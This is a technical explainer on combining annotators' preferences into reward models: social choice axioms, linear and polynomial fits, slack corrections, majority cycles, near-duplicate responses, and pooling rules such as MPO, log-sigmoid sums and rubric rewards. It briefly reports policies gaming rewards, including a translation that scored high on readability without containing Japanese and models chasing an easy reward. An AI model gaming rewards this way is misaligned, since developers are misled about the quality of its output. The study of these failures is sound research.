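The Borda theorem assumes that the reward can take any value for each response. Under that assumption, the standard fit respects unanimous preferences. If every annotator prefers y to y', then y does better than y' against any third response, so y has the higher Borda score and gets the higher reward. But a real reward model must score responses that no annotator has seen, so it computes rewards from features that many responses share. Changing one response's reward then changes others, and the fit is no longer guaranteed to respect unanimous preferences.

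Ge and colleagues study this problem with two axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences form a consistent ranking and the reward model can express that ranking, the reward reproduces it. The standard fit violates the second axiom even when every response has its own score, as in the colour example.

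### The linear social choice model

A developer can build a reward model by removing a language model's final layer and adding one that outputs a single number. If the rest of the model stays fixed, each response y has a fixed list of d numbers, its feature vector x(y). Training only chooses a weight for each feature:

r(y) = θ1·x1(y) + … + θd·xd(y).

Ge and colleagues call the resulting aggregation problem linear social choice. They assume that each annotator also ranks responses by a weighted sum of these features, using personal weights. The developer sees the rankings but not the weights, and must choose one set of weights, θ, for everyone.

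Such a reward cannot produce every ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with three responses and a single feature, which takes the values 0, 1 and 2. The reward can only rise or fall with the feature, so the middle response never comes first. In general, d features can give d + 1 responses any rewards, unless the feature vectors line up in a special way. Unanimity is therefore safe for small sets of responses but uncertain when the responses outnumber the features, as they do in practice.

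Ge and colleagues prove that fitting a linear reward can violate both axioms, for a broad class of convex losses that includes the Bradley–Terry loss. (Their printed proof contains an incorrect weight vector, but Nasipuri and colleagues note that one can correct it.)

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) applies the model to written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, in place of annotators. A few principles are more likely to agree unanimously than hundreds of people are. Violating unanimity would mean giving the higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more harmful.

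### How a fit can reverse a unanimous preference

Hollender and Kraiczy's simplest example has one annotator and three responses, here called K, L and M. In this version, the annotator weights the first feature 0.5 and the second 1, and always picks the response with the higher weighted total. The developer fits θ, which must have length 1, to all three comparisons.

| | Features | Annotator's own reward | Fitted reward |
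|---|---|---|---|
| K | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| L | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| M | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The annotator prefers M to L, but the fitted reward ranks L higher. The reward gap is θ1 between K and L, 1.1·θ1 − 0.1·θ2 between K and M, and 0.1·(θ2 − θ1) between M and L. Increasing θ1 therefore improves the fit to the two comparisons with K a lot and worsens the fit to the third slightly. Since the length of θ is limited, nearly all the weight goes to the first feature. The fitted θ is about (1.00, 0.06), with a total loss of 1.34. The best weights that don't rank L above M have a loss of 1.49.

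Without the limit on length, the developer could multiply the annotator's own weights by a large number and bring the loss close to zero. But disagreement between annotators has a similar effect to the limit. A disputed comparison adds log(1 + e^(−t)) to the loss for annotators on one side and log(1 + e^t) for those on the other, so a large gap t in either direction makes the loss large.

Hollender and Kraiczy construct such a violation with three annotators and four responses. The version below uses their rankings but different features. Two annotators consider only helpfulness, and the third considers only harmlessness.

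| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted reward, one free score per response | Fitted reward, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 41 | 80 | 1.14 | −0.05 |
| R | 42 | 20 | 1.14 | 0.14 |
| S | 90 | 10 | 1.51 | 0.75 |

Q is more helpful and more harmless than P, so all three annotators prefer it. With free scores, Q gets a much higher reward than P, but the linear fit ranks Q below P. The fitted weights are 0.012 per point of helpfulness and −0.003 per point of harmlessness, although no annotator objects to harmlessness.

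The negative weight on harmlessness comes from R. Two of the three annotators prefer R to P and Q, even though it is only one or two points more helpful. If the weight on helpfulness were large enough to turn those few points into a sizeable gap, S would get a very large reward. R differs from P and Q mainly in being far less harmless, so penalising harmlessness is the easiest way to match the majority's choices. Q then loses reward for its extra 20 points of harmlessness.

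The features allow a better result, since a reward based on helpfulness alone would satisfy both axioms. However, a different θ gives a lower Bradley–Terry loss.

### More flexible reward models

A quadratic function of the two scores would fix this example, because it can give the four responses any rewards. But Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the same problem occurs with larger sets of responses. For polynomials of any degree d, they use two features and three annotators to construct d(d + 1) + 2 responses for which every best-fitting polynomial violates both axioms. That is 8 responses for quadratics and 112 for degree 10.

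Hollender and Kraiczy start with P and Q at the same point and calculate the best free scores for this case. They then place the other responses so that the function −x1 − x2, and no other polynomial of degree d, produces these scores. Finally, they move Q slightly so that it is better than P on both features. The best polynomial changes only a little, so it still decreases as both features improve, and Q gets a lower reward than P.

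Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for Pareto optimality in small neural networks with one hidden layer, where each unit's output is zero below a threshold and rises linearly above it. The construction uses 27 responses for a network with two hidden units and 1,683 for one with ten. The networks' parameters must also stay within a fixed bound. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

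These theorems show that for a fixed model size, there is some dataset on which every model of that size fails, but not that such datasets are common. For any given set of responses, a large enough network can approximate free scores, though its scores for new responses may still contradict unanimous preferences.

### Spreading comparisons evenly

Hollender and Kraiczy also ask whether better data could restore Pareto optimality for linear rewards. In the linear model, a comparison between y and y' depends only on the difference x(y) − x(y'). The direction of this difference determines who prefers y, and its length affects how much the comparison influences the fit.

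The fitted reward satisfies Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover all directions uniformly and all have the same length, and if at least two annotators have weights that point in different directions. This holds for every possible pair of responses, including pairs nobody has compared.

The proof uses the symmetry of the data, which means that for a given length of θ, each annotator's part of the loss depends only on the angle between θ and that annotator's weights, and falls as the angle shrinks. If θ ranked some pair against everyone's preference, some rotation towards the direction everyone prefers would bring it closer to every annotator's weights. This would lower the loss, so θ could not have been the best fit.

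Uniform directions are not enough if the lengths vary with direction. The developer can fix this by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. Covering the directions uniformly is harder and may require reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons this would take.

Pairwise majority consistency can still fail with uniform data, but Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it is desirable here. If 51% of annotators have one set of weights and 49% have another, the axiom requires θ to follow the 51% completely, and a small shift in group sizes would reverse the result.

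### A rule based on majority wins

Ge and colleagues change the rule instead of the data. They first fit the reward only to the majority's choice on each pair. This guarantees pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto optimality, which no linear rule can guarantee if it uses only which response each majority prefers. Such a rule treats a 51% majority and a unanimous one alike, so when it can't satisfy every majority, it may go against a unanimous one.

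The proposed rule builds a ranking from the top down. For each position, it goes through the remaining responses in Copeland's order, which sorts them by how many other responses each beats in a pairwise majority vote. It picks the first one that some setting of the reward model's parameters θ can place there without changing the positions already filled or reversing a unanimous preference. This rule satisfies both axioms. It also ranks a response first whenever a majority of annotators do, and moving the winner up in an annotator's ranking never makes it lose.

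The rule has several costs:

- For m responses, it may have to solve on the order of m² linear programs.
- It assumes that the features can express every annotator's ranking. As Nasipuri and colleagues point out, if no θ respects all the unanimous preferences, the rule returns nothing.
- Two groups that would each choose the same ranking may choose a different one when they merge.
- It determines a ranking but not the sizes of the reward gaps, which the trained policy depends on.

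In the four-response example, this rule ranks the responses by helpfulness alone, so S comes first even though it is the least harmless. A rule can therefore satisfy both axioms while giving the third annotator almost no influence.

### Adding slack

Nasipuri and colleagues keep the features and the annotators' rankings as they are, and add an individual correction, called slack, to each response's reward:

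r(y) = θ·x(y) + ε(y).

A linear program finds the smallest total absolute slack for which every unanimous or majority preference has a reward gap of at least η. Each weight in θ must lie between −1 and 1. If the majority preferences form cycles, the method drops enough of them to break the cycles but keeps every unanimous preference. A solution therefore always exists, even if the features cannot express the annotators' rankings.

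With m responses, the smallest total slack is at most η·⌊m²/4⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. Setting θ to zero and spacing the corrections η apart gives this total. For four responses, the corrections are 1.5η, 0.5η, −0.5η and −1.5η, whose absolute values add up to 4η. Nasipuri and colleagues also construct cases where everyone agrees on the ranking but the responses have almost identical features, and these cases need at least half the bound.

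If η is at most 1/m², the total is at most 1/4 whatever the features are. A small total is therefore not evidence that the features nearly suffice unless one compares it with η.

The main drawback is that only responses in the dataset have corrections. For a new response, the developer has only θ, and θ alone may violate the axioms. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore propose a second program, which also penalises θ for each comparison it gets wrong or doesn't separate by η. A larger penalty generally reduces θ's errors but increases the slack. The total slack still cannot exceed (η + Δ√d)·⌊m²/4⌋, where Δ is the largest distance between the features of two responses in a constrained pair.

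The test data came from the Habermas Machine, a project in which groups of five people ranked four statements that a language model had written on a topic for deliberation. Each trial used 500 such rankings, with 2,000 statements and 768 features. The table gives the average share of preferences that θ reversed without any slack.

| | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
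| Bradley–Terry fit | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest total slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Slack with penalty for errors | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

Violations fell from 17.51% to 1.39%. This is a drop of 16.12 percentage points, or about 92% of the violations, though Nasipuri and colleagues describe it as a 16.12% reduction. The features could therefore express most of these preferences, and the Bradley–Terry loss accounts for most of the failures.

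However, they measured violations on the same pairs they used for fitting. With 768 weights and only 500 questions, some of the improvement may not carry over to new statements. The comparison also favours their methods because these are designed to match majority preferences directly, whereas the Bradley–Terry fit also depends on the size of each majority.

### Richer features and majority cycles

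No single reward can fit preferences that form a cycle, even with perfect features. Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's excess loss, meaning its loss above the theoretical minimum, into two parts. The embedding loss comes from features that cannot tell some responses apart. The agreement cost comes from preferences that, given those features, are still inconsistent with any single reward.

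In the paper's example, the annotators prefer y1 to y2, y2 to y3, and y3 to y1, each at a mean rate of 2/3. The responses have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the reward model uses only the first feature, it can't distinguish y1 from y3 and treats them as one response. That merged response beats y2 two thirds of the time when it is y1 and one third of the time when it is y3, so its average win rate is one half, which hides the cycle.

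With both features, the model can distinguish all three responses, but a reward that matched every rate would need gaps of log 2 all the way round the cycle. These gaps add up to 3·log 2, or about 2.08, whereas the gaps of any actual reward around a cycle add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward. The excess losses, averaged over the three pairs, are:

| | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
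|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both features | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The second feature only moves the loss from one column to the other. This loss may not affect the policy. With a uniform reference model and equal rewards, the policy produces each response a third of the time, which is also the maximal lottery for this cycle. If the majorities differed in size, the two methods would generally give different results.

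Dong and colleagues tested the trade-off on synthetic preferences, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot dialogues. As they increased the number of feature dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. They found the same pattern for rewards derived from direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy without a separate reward model.

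The cycles don't fully explain the rise in the total loss. Adding features to an existing set can't increase the lowest achievable loss on the same comparisons, because the model can still use any reward that ignores the new features. If the total rises anyway, the likely cause is imperfect fitting or sampling error. The decomposition still helps a developer see how much of the remaining loss better features could remove.

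In practice, developers often train the features and the reward together. This training can be repeated in rounds, with each new policy supplying the next responses to compare. Dong and colleagues prove that these rounds do not necessarily reduce either the embedding error or the frequency of cycles. In a synthetic test with ten rounds, the total excess loss increased.

### Near-duplicate responses

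Language models often produce many versions of the same answer that differ slightly in wording or order. Halpern and colleagues explain that the number of these paraphrases can affect the rewards of unrelated responses, because a Borda score depends on the sampled opponents.

In the colour example, red gets a higher reward than blue only if green makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. With one response of each colour, green's share is a third and red comes first. Adding three paraphrases of the blue response reduces green's share to a sixth, so blue overtakes red even though nobody's preferences have changed.

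Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang define robustness to duplicate responses in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025). If the developer adds a response very similar to an existing one, the two should get nearly the same reward, and the rewards of all the earlier responses should barely change. The standard Bradley–Terry fit violates this requirement.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang weight each response by the share of the response space that is closer to it than to any other candidate. They multiply the loss for each comparison by the weights of both responses and add a small penalty to keep the rewards finite. If the four versions of blue divide blue's original region, their combined weight equals blue's original weight. If the three colours also have regions of equal size, red comes first again. They prove that this method is robust as long as similar responses have similar preference rates.

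The guarantee depends on how the developer measures similarity. Two medical answers may differ only by the word "not", and a measure that treats them as near-duplicates would be dangerous. The weights also depend on the space of possible responses the developer chooses. A strange response with no close neighbours may get a large weight just because it is the nearest candidate to a large empty region.

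Maximal lotteries are unaffected by exact duplicates. But Halpern and colleagues point out that near-duplicates can still change them, however close the copies are.

### Evidence from real preferences

None of these papers tests a deployed reward model for violations of the two axioms, and Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical. The closest evidence comes from the deliberation data, where the linear Bradley–Terry model reversed 2.24% of unanimous preferences. That model used fixed features from a small text encoder, whereas developers often train all the layers of a reward model, so the rate for a deployed model could be quite different.

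Five people can also agree unanimously when the wider population doesn't. If 70% of a population prefers one statement, a random panel of five will unanimously prefer the other about once in 400 cases. Some of the reversals may therefore match what most people would have chosen.

Halpern and colleagues consider perfect unanimity unlikely in practice, but they regard violations as important because a violation goes against the strongest possible sign of consensus. A developer with separate ratings for each principle could measure violations directly by counting how often the reward model gives a higher score to a response that is worse on every principle.

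## Combining several reward models by an explicit formula

A developer who wants to choose the pooling rule deliberately can learn a separate reward for each annotator, group or criterion and combine them with a formula. Park and colleagues reduce the data needed from each annotator by training shared features on everyone's comparisons and learning only a short list of weights for each person. They tested this on the five most prolific annotators in a summarisation dataset, with 5,373 comparisons each. With an 8-billion-parameter language model, the individual rewards predicted these annotators' choices better than a single shared reward did.

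An explicit formula also makes Pareto optimality easy to achieve. If every annotator's reward is higher for one response than for another, the combined reward will be too, as long as the formula increases with each annotator's reward. Any violations must then come from errors in the individual rewards.

### Weighted sums and ensemble averages

The most common formula is the weighted sum,

R(y) = w1·r1(y) + … + wn·rn(y).

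If the weights sum to one, the target of training on the weighted sum R is the logarithmic pool of the annotators' posteriors. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes using a weighted sum as the standard approach when developers train on several objectives, and says the weights need careful tuning.

Reward-model ensembles use the same formula for models that are all meant to measure the same thing. Disagreement between these models is error, so averaging can cancel some of it, but more accurate models should count for more. In *CSPF*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three public reward models with two ways of combining their scores. The table shows how often, on two datasets, each method picked the response people preferred.

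| | LM-Arena | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| ArmoRM | 54.6% | 55.1% |
| OffsetBias | 48.6% | 55.8% |
| Average of standardised scores | 56.5% | 58.9% |
| Sum of log-sigmoid scores (explained below) | 56.6% | 59.5% |

Both combinations did worse than Skywork alone, probably because they gave the two weaker models as much weight as the strongest. Zhang and colleagues reached 68.0% and 61.7% by combining the models' internal representations instead of their scores. However, they trained that method on LM-Arena comparisons, and Skywork alone reached 66.8% and 61.2% with similar training, so most of the gain came from the training.

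### How the scale of a reward changes its weight

In a weighted sum, multiplying a reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying its weight by ten. Separately trained reward models have no common unit, so models with equal weights can have very unequal influence on the sum.

Many developers now train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers a response's probability. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that when the rewards in a sum are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the sum. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations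 are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has almost no effect on training.

In one experiment, Ichihara and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability scores varied more. Under GRPO, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 but accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and a judge model preferred the result to the untrained model's translations only 36% of the time. One output scored 0.99 for readability without containing any Japanese. When they standardised each reward separately before adding them, accuracy rose from 0.65 to 0.66 and readability from 0.67 to 0.69, and the judge preferred the new translations 69% of the time.

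Standardising suits criteria whose units are arbitrary, but among annotators it also removes differences in how much people care. Suppose we replace annotator 2 with someone who has the same ranking but rewards one tenth as large, so they pick C over A only 59% of the time. The table shows the equal-weight pool with β = 1 and a uniform reference model.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the original rewards | 0.520 | 0.375 | 0.105 |
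| Average of the standardised rewards | 0.265 | 0.470 | 0.265 |

The standard deviations are 1.51 for annotator 1 and 0.15 for the milder annotator. Dividing each annotator's rewards by their standard deviation gives the milder annotator ten times as much weight as annotator 1 and has the same effect as lowering β to 0.27. The developer may not notice either change, because the stated weights are still equal.

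The weights also vary with the sampled responses. Suppose eight responses face two pass-or-fail checks, and four pass the first while seven pass the second. After standardising, the gap between passing and failing is 1.9 for the first check and 2.8 for the second, so a check that nearly every response passes counts for more.

Dividing the summed reward by its standard deviation can also hide how much better one response is than another. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, considers two responses and two pass-or-fail checks. If one response passes both checks and the other passes neither, their advantages are 0.71 and −0.71. The advantages are the same if the better response passes only one check. Standardising each check before adding them gives ±1.41 in the first case and ±0.71 in the second. According to the paper, recent work with several rewards generally adds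 them up and applies GRPO directly, although DeepSeek omitted the division by the standard deviation for its V3.2 model.

*BalCapRL* (2026) adds that summing the rewards first gives the same advantage to all responses with the same total, even if their scores on individual criteria differ. This is not a problem if the weights express the trade-offs the developer wants, since a weighted sum is supposed to treat such responses alike.

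### Protecting the worst-off annotator

A developer who worries about minorities can score each response by its lowest reward from any annotator. For annotators 1 and 2, the minimum rewards are −3.56 for A, −0.92 for B and −3.56 for C, which gives B a probability of 0.875. The minimum depends on the arbitrary constants in the rewards, as the section on logarithmic pooling showed.

MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, applies the minimum to annotators' expected rewards instead of to each response. It looks for the policy with the highest value of

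min over k of E[rk(y)] − β·KL(π, π0).

The constants matter here too, because adding 5 to all of annotator 2's rewards makes annotator 1's own posterior the best policy.

Mixing Preference Optimization (MPO), the method of Wang, Gui and colleagues, removes the constants by replacing each reward with

β·log(πk(y)/π0(y)).

This differs from the original reward only by a constant. The objective for annotator k then becomes −β·KL(π, πk), so maximising the minimum across annotators minimises the largest shortfall on any annotator's training objective.

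The main theorem in *MPO* says that the best policy is a logarithmic pool of the annotators' finished policies,

π(y) ∝ π1(y)^λ1 · … · πn(y)^λn,

with weights λ that sum to one. As shown under logarithmic pooling, the lowest average shortfall for fixed weights is β·log c, where c is the pool's rescaling constant. The largest shortfall can never be below the average, so log c for every choice of weights sets a lower limit on it. A minimax theorem shows that the highest of these limits is achievable. The method therefore looks for the weights that make log c as large as possible, averaged over prompts.

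To find them, Wang, Gui and colleagues start with equal weights. At each step they draw a prompt and 40 responses from the reference model, and estimate how log c changes with each weight. They multiply each weight by an exponential factor based on this estimate, then rescale the weights to sum to one. A policy gains weight if it gives low probability to the responses the pool favours. This procedure, called mirror descent, requires no further training of the language models. (The printed algorithm leaves out a division by the reference probabilities that the derivation includes.)

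For annotators 1 and 2, the weights are equal by symmetry, so B again gets 0.542. B gets the same value if 90% of annotators resemble annotator 1 and 10% resemble annotator 2, because the largest shortfall doesn't depend on how many people hold a preference. Even one annotator in a million could shift the pool this much. Max-min pooling therefore protects small groups, but also individuals with harmful or careless preferences.

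This rule loses external Bayesianity because its weights depend on the posteriors. If both annotators update on the fact-check that halves the likelihood of C before pooling, annotator 1's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.49, and C gets a probability of 0.134. If the developer updates the finished pool instead, C gets 0.129. The weights are also the same for every prompt, so someone can still do badly on particular questions.

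In a test on film reviews, Wang, Gui and colleagues combined a model trained for positive sentiment with one trained for brevity. The weight on sentiment settled at 0.386, which gave a better worst case than any of six evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1. In a larger test with a 7-billion-parameter model, they combined policies for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared the results with the reference model's responses. These are the win rates at β = 0.5, leaving out ties:

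| | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the models' parameters | 51.9% | 53.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1% | 53.8% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| MPO | 54.9% | 53.1% | 57.1% | 53.1% |

At β = 0.1, MPO again had the highest minimum, but only at 46.3%, against 44.8% and 44.6% for the other methods, so all three were less helpful than the reference model. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the pooling rule, because MaxMin-RLHF used standardised scores from public reward models, whereas MPO combined policies trained directly on comparisons.

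### From minimum to maximum

Park and colleagues place the minimum, the average and the maximum in one family, with a parameter α:

Rα(y) = (1/α) · log[(1/n) · Σ exp(α·ri(y))].

At α = 0 the formula becomes the plain average of the rewards. As α falls towards −∞, it approaches the lowest reward, and as α rises towards +∞, it approaches the highest. For probabilities, they use the family mentioned under logarithmic pooling, in which the pool is proportional to (Σ πi(y)^α)^(1/α). For annotators 1 and 2, with β = 1, both families give the same results:

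| α | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ (minimum) | 0.063 | 0.875 | 0.063 |
| −1 | 0.109 | 0.783 | 0.109 |
| 0 (logarithmic pooling) | 0.229 | 0.542 | 0.229 |
| 1 (linear pooling) | 0.360 | 0.280 | 0.360 |
| +∞ (maximum) | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.417 |

Park and colleagues support the family with six axioms from social choice theory, two of which cause difficulties. Under the other four, the combined reward should rise with each annotator's reward, vary continuously, and not depend on which annotator holds which reward. Annotators who are indifferent between two responses should also not affect how the group ranks those responses.

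The Pigou–Dalton principle favours moving reward from a better-off annotator to a worse-off one. The formula violates this principle when α is positive. At α = 1, rewards of 0 and 2 combine to 1.43, while rewards of 1 and 1 combine to 1, so the unequal rewards score higher. At α = 0, both pairs combine to 1. The principle therefore supports rules between the average and the minimum, and counts against linear pooling.

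Translation independence requires that adding constants to the rewards not change the ranking of responses. Every member of the family satisfies this if the constant is the same for all annotators. The paper's appendix states the axiom with a separate constant for each annotator, and only α = 0 satisfies that version.

The same constants undermine the claimed equivalence between combining rewards and pooling probabilities. Under the Plackett–Luce model, exp(ri(y)) equals Zi·πi(y), where Zi is annotator i's normalising total. At α = 0 the totals multiply into a single factor that cancels, but at any other α they act as weights on the annotators. The proof sets all the totals equal because the annotators' rewards share a bound, but a shared bound does not imply equal totals.

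For example, suppose annotator 2 likes B and C equally, with rewards of −3.56, 0 and 0. Both annotators' rewards now run from −3.56 to 0, but their totals are 1.43 and 2.03. At α = 1, the two methods give different pools:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine the rewards | 0.298 | 0.405 | 0.298 |
| Pool the probabilities | 0.357 | 0.386 | 0.256 |

Combining rewards gives more influence to the annotator who likes two responses. This problem does not appear in the running example because the annotators are mirror images and so have equal totals. MPO's normalisation would restore the equivalence by making every total one.

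The two versions also satisfy different axioms. When rewards are combined, updating before or after pooling gives the same result for every α, as long as the constants stay fixed in between, because shared evidence adds the same amount to every annotator's reward for a response. However, the result depends on the arbitrary constants. Pooling normalised probabilities removes that dependence, but the order then matters at every α except 0. Logarithmic pooling (α = 0) is the only member of the family that avoids both problems.

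### Misreporting and payments

Rules that protect the worst-off are easy to exploit. In an example from Park and colleagues, one annotator wants two answers to have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while everyone else wants 0.2 and 0.8. The developer takes the lowest reported probability for each answer and rescales them to sum to 1. If everyone reports honestly, the result is 1/3 and 2/3. If the lone annotator instead reports 13/15 and 2/15, the lowest values are 0.2 and 2/15, which rescale to exactly the 0.6 and 0.4 that annotator wanted, however many others disagree.

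MPO's flexible weights offer some protection against exaggerated rewards. If annotator 1 doubles their reported rewards, their true expected reward rises from −1.31 to −0.91, compared with −0.74 when the weights are fixed and equal.

To remove the incentive entirely, Park and colleagues adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory. The developer chooses the pool that minimises the total distance from all the reports. Annotator i then pays

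(others' total distance from the chosen pool) − (others' lowest possible total distance).

Annotator i's payment is the harm that their report does to everyone else. Their own distance plus this payment equals the whole group's total distance, minus an amount they cannot influence. The pool minimises that total if the annotator reports honestly, so lying cannot help.

Consider annotators 1 and 2, with KL(π, πi) as the distance. If both are honest, annotator 1 has a distance of 0.66 and pays 0.66. Doubling the reported rewards cuts the distance to 0.23 but raises the payment to 1.34, so the total loss grows from 1.32 to 1.57. (Park and colleagues pair logarithmic pooling with the KL divergence without reversing its arguments. As they define the distance, it would lead to linear pooling.)

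The scheme assumes that annotators care about the trained model and that money can compensate them for a pooled result they dislike. But hired annotators may care mostly about their pay. Honest people with unusual views also pay more than those who agree with the rest, which could drive away the minorities the developer wanted to hear from. Park and colleagues suggest that a government agency could impose these costs, or that a company could adjust what it pays its annotators.

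### Log-sigmoid rewards

A weighted sum lets a very high score on one criterion make up for a poor score on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, want responses that are good on every criterion. They call a response good on criterion i if people would prefer it to a reference response, whose reward is r̄i. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this has probability σ(ri(y) − r̄i). If the judgements on different criteria are independent given the response, the probability that it is good on all of them is the product, so the combined reward is

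R(y) = Σ log σ(ri(y) − r̄i).

This formula is multiplicative pooling at β = 1, with σ(ri − r̄i) as the likelihood for each criterion. Using the sigmoid makes the Bayesian reading less artificial, because its value never exceeds one, as a likelihood requires, and because people can observe whether a response beats the reference. Subtracting r̄i removes the arbitrary constant in ri.

Suppose one response beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both criteria, and another does so with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. Both have the same total reward under the original rewards. The log-sigmoid formula makes the balanced response about 1.8 times as probable, because 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81 and 0.45 × 0.99 is about 0.45. The formula also gives little reward for tiny improvements. Raising the chance of beating the reference from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies a response's probability by about 10 under the original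 reward, but by only about 1.01 after the transformation.

Choosing the reference is much like choosing weights. If B is the reference for annotators 1 and 2, the pool is (0.138, 0.724, 0.138). If A is the reference, it becomes (0.460, 0.490, 0.050). Annotator 2 finds B and C much better than A, so both are nearly certain to count as good. Annotator 2's preference for C over B then has almost no effect on the pool. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues acknowledge that a low reference for one reward shifts emphasis to the others.

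In tests with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, the method produced more responses that beat the original model's median on both criteria than the best weighted sum did, at every distance from the reference model. At small distances, where the model rarely exploits errors in the reward model, the researchers attribute the gain mainly to requiring both qualities. At larger distances, the transformation also discouraged tricks such as telling users to consult a professional.

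The table compares the formulas on three requirements. "Normalised" refers to MPO's normalisation.

| Combined reward | Preserves unanimity | Order of updating irrelevant | Unaffected by each annotator's constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Average of standardised rewards | No | No | Yes |
| Minimum of original rewards | Yes | Yes | No |
| Minimum of normalised rewards | Yes | No | Yes |
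| Max-min with normalised rewards | Yes | No | Yes |
| Log-sigmoid sum | No | No | Yes |

### Rubric scores

A rubric lists requirements that a program or a judge model checks separately. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, describe three common ways to combine K checks, each scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

- The pass rate averages the scores. It corresponds to equal-weight logarithmic pooling of the policies that each check alone would produce.
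- A weighted sum gives some checks more influence, and is logarithmic pooling with unequal weights if they sum to one.
- The all-pass reward multiplies the scores, which for zeros and ones is the same as taking the minimum. As β approaches zero, its target is the reference model conditioned on passing every check.

With ten checks and β = 0.1, failing one check divides a response's probability by about 2.7 if the reward is the pass rate, and by about 22,000 if it is the all-pass reward. The pass rate is therefore dangerous if one of the checks is for, say, instructions for making a weapon. But the all-pass reward gives the same score to a response that fails one check as to one that fails all ten, so training gets no signal until some response passes all of them.

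Yamashita and colleagues show that a high pass rate can hide a failure. They trained a small policy to write programs that print "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 11 and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, with each number from 1 to 60 as a separate check. After 153,600 sampled programs, the policy trained on the pass rate passed an average of 98.07% of the checks, but its chance of handling 33, the only multiple of both in that range, was 0.03%.

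Raising the weight of an important reward may not help if another reward is much easier to maximise. Liu and colleagues find that models often maximise the easy reward regardless of the weights. They recommend counting the easy reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold, for example rewarding brevity only in correct answers. In their experiments, this works better than larger weights. The easy reward must never be negative, or reaching the threshold could lower the total.

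Yamashita and colleagues avoid setting trade-offs. They count one response as better than another only if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more, and leave all other pairs unranked. Training then raises the probability of rankings that agree with these comparisons. In every run on the program-writing task, across three pairs of divisors, this method reached a 90% chance of a fully correct program after about 100,000 samples. Training with the all-pass reward never reached that level within 512,000 samples, and training with the pass rate reached it in 7 of 15 runs.

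The method works there because a single program can satisfy every check. It would learn nothing from annotators 1 and 2, who disagree about every pair of responses.
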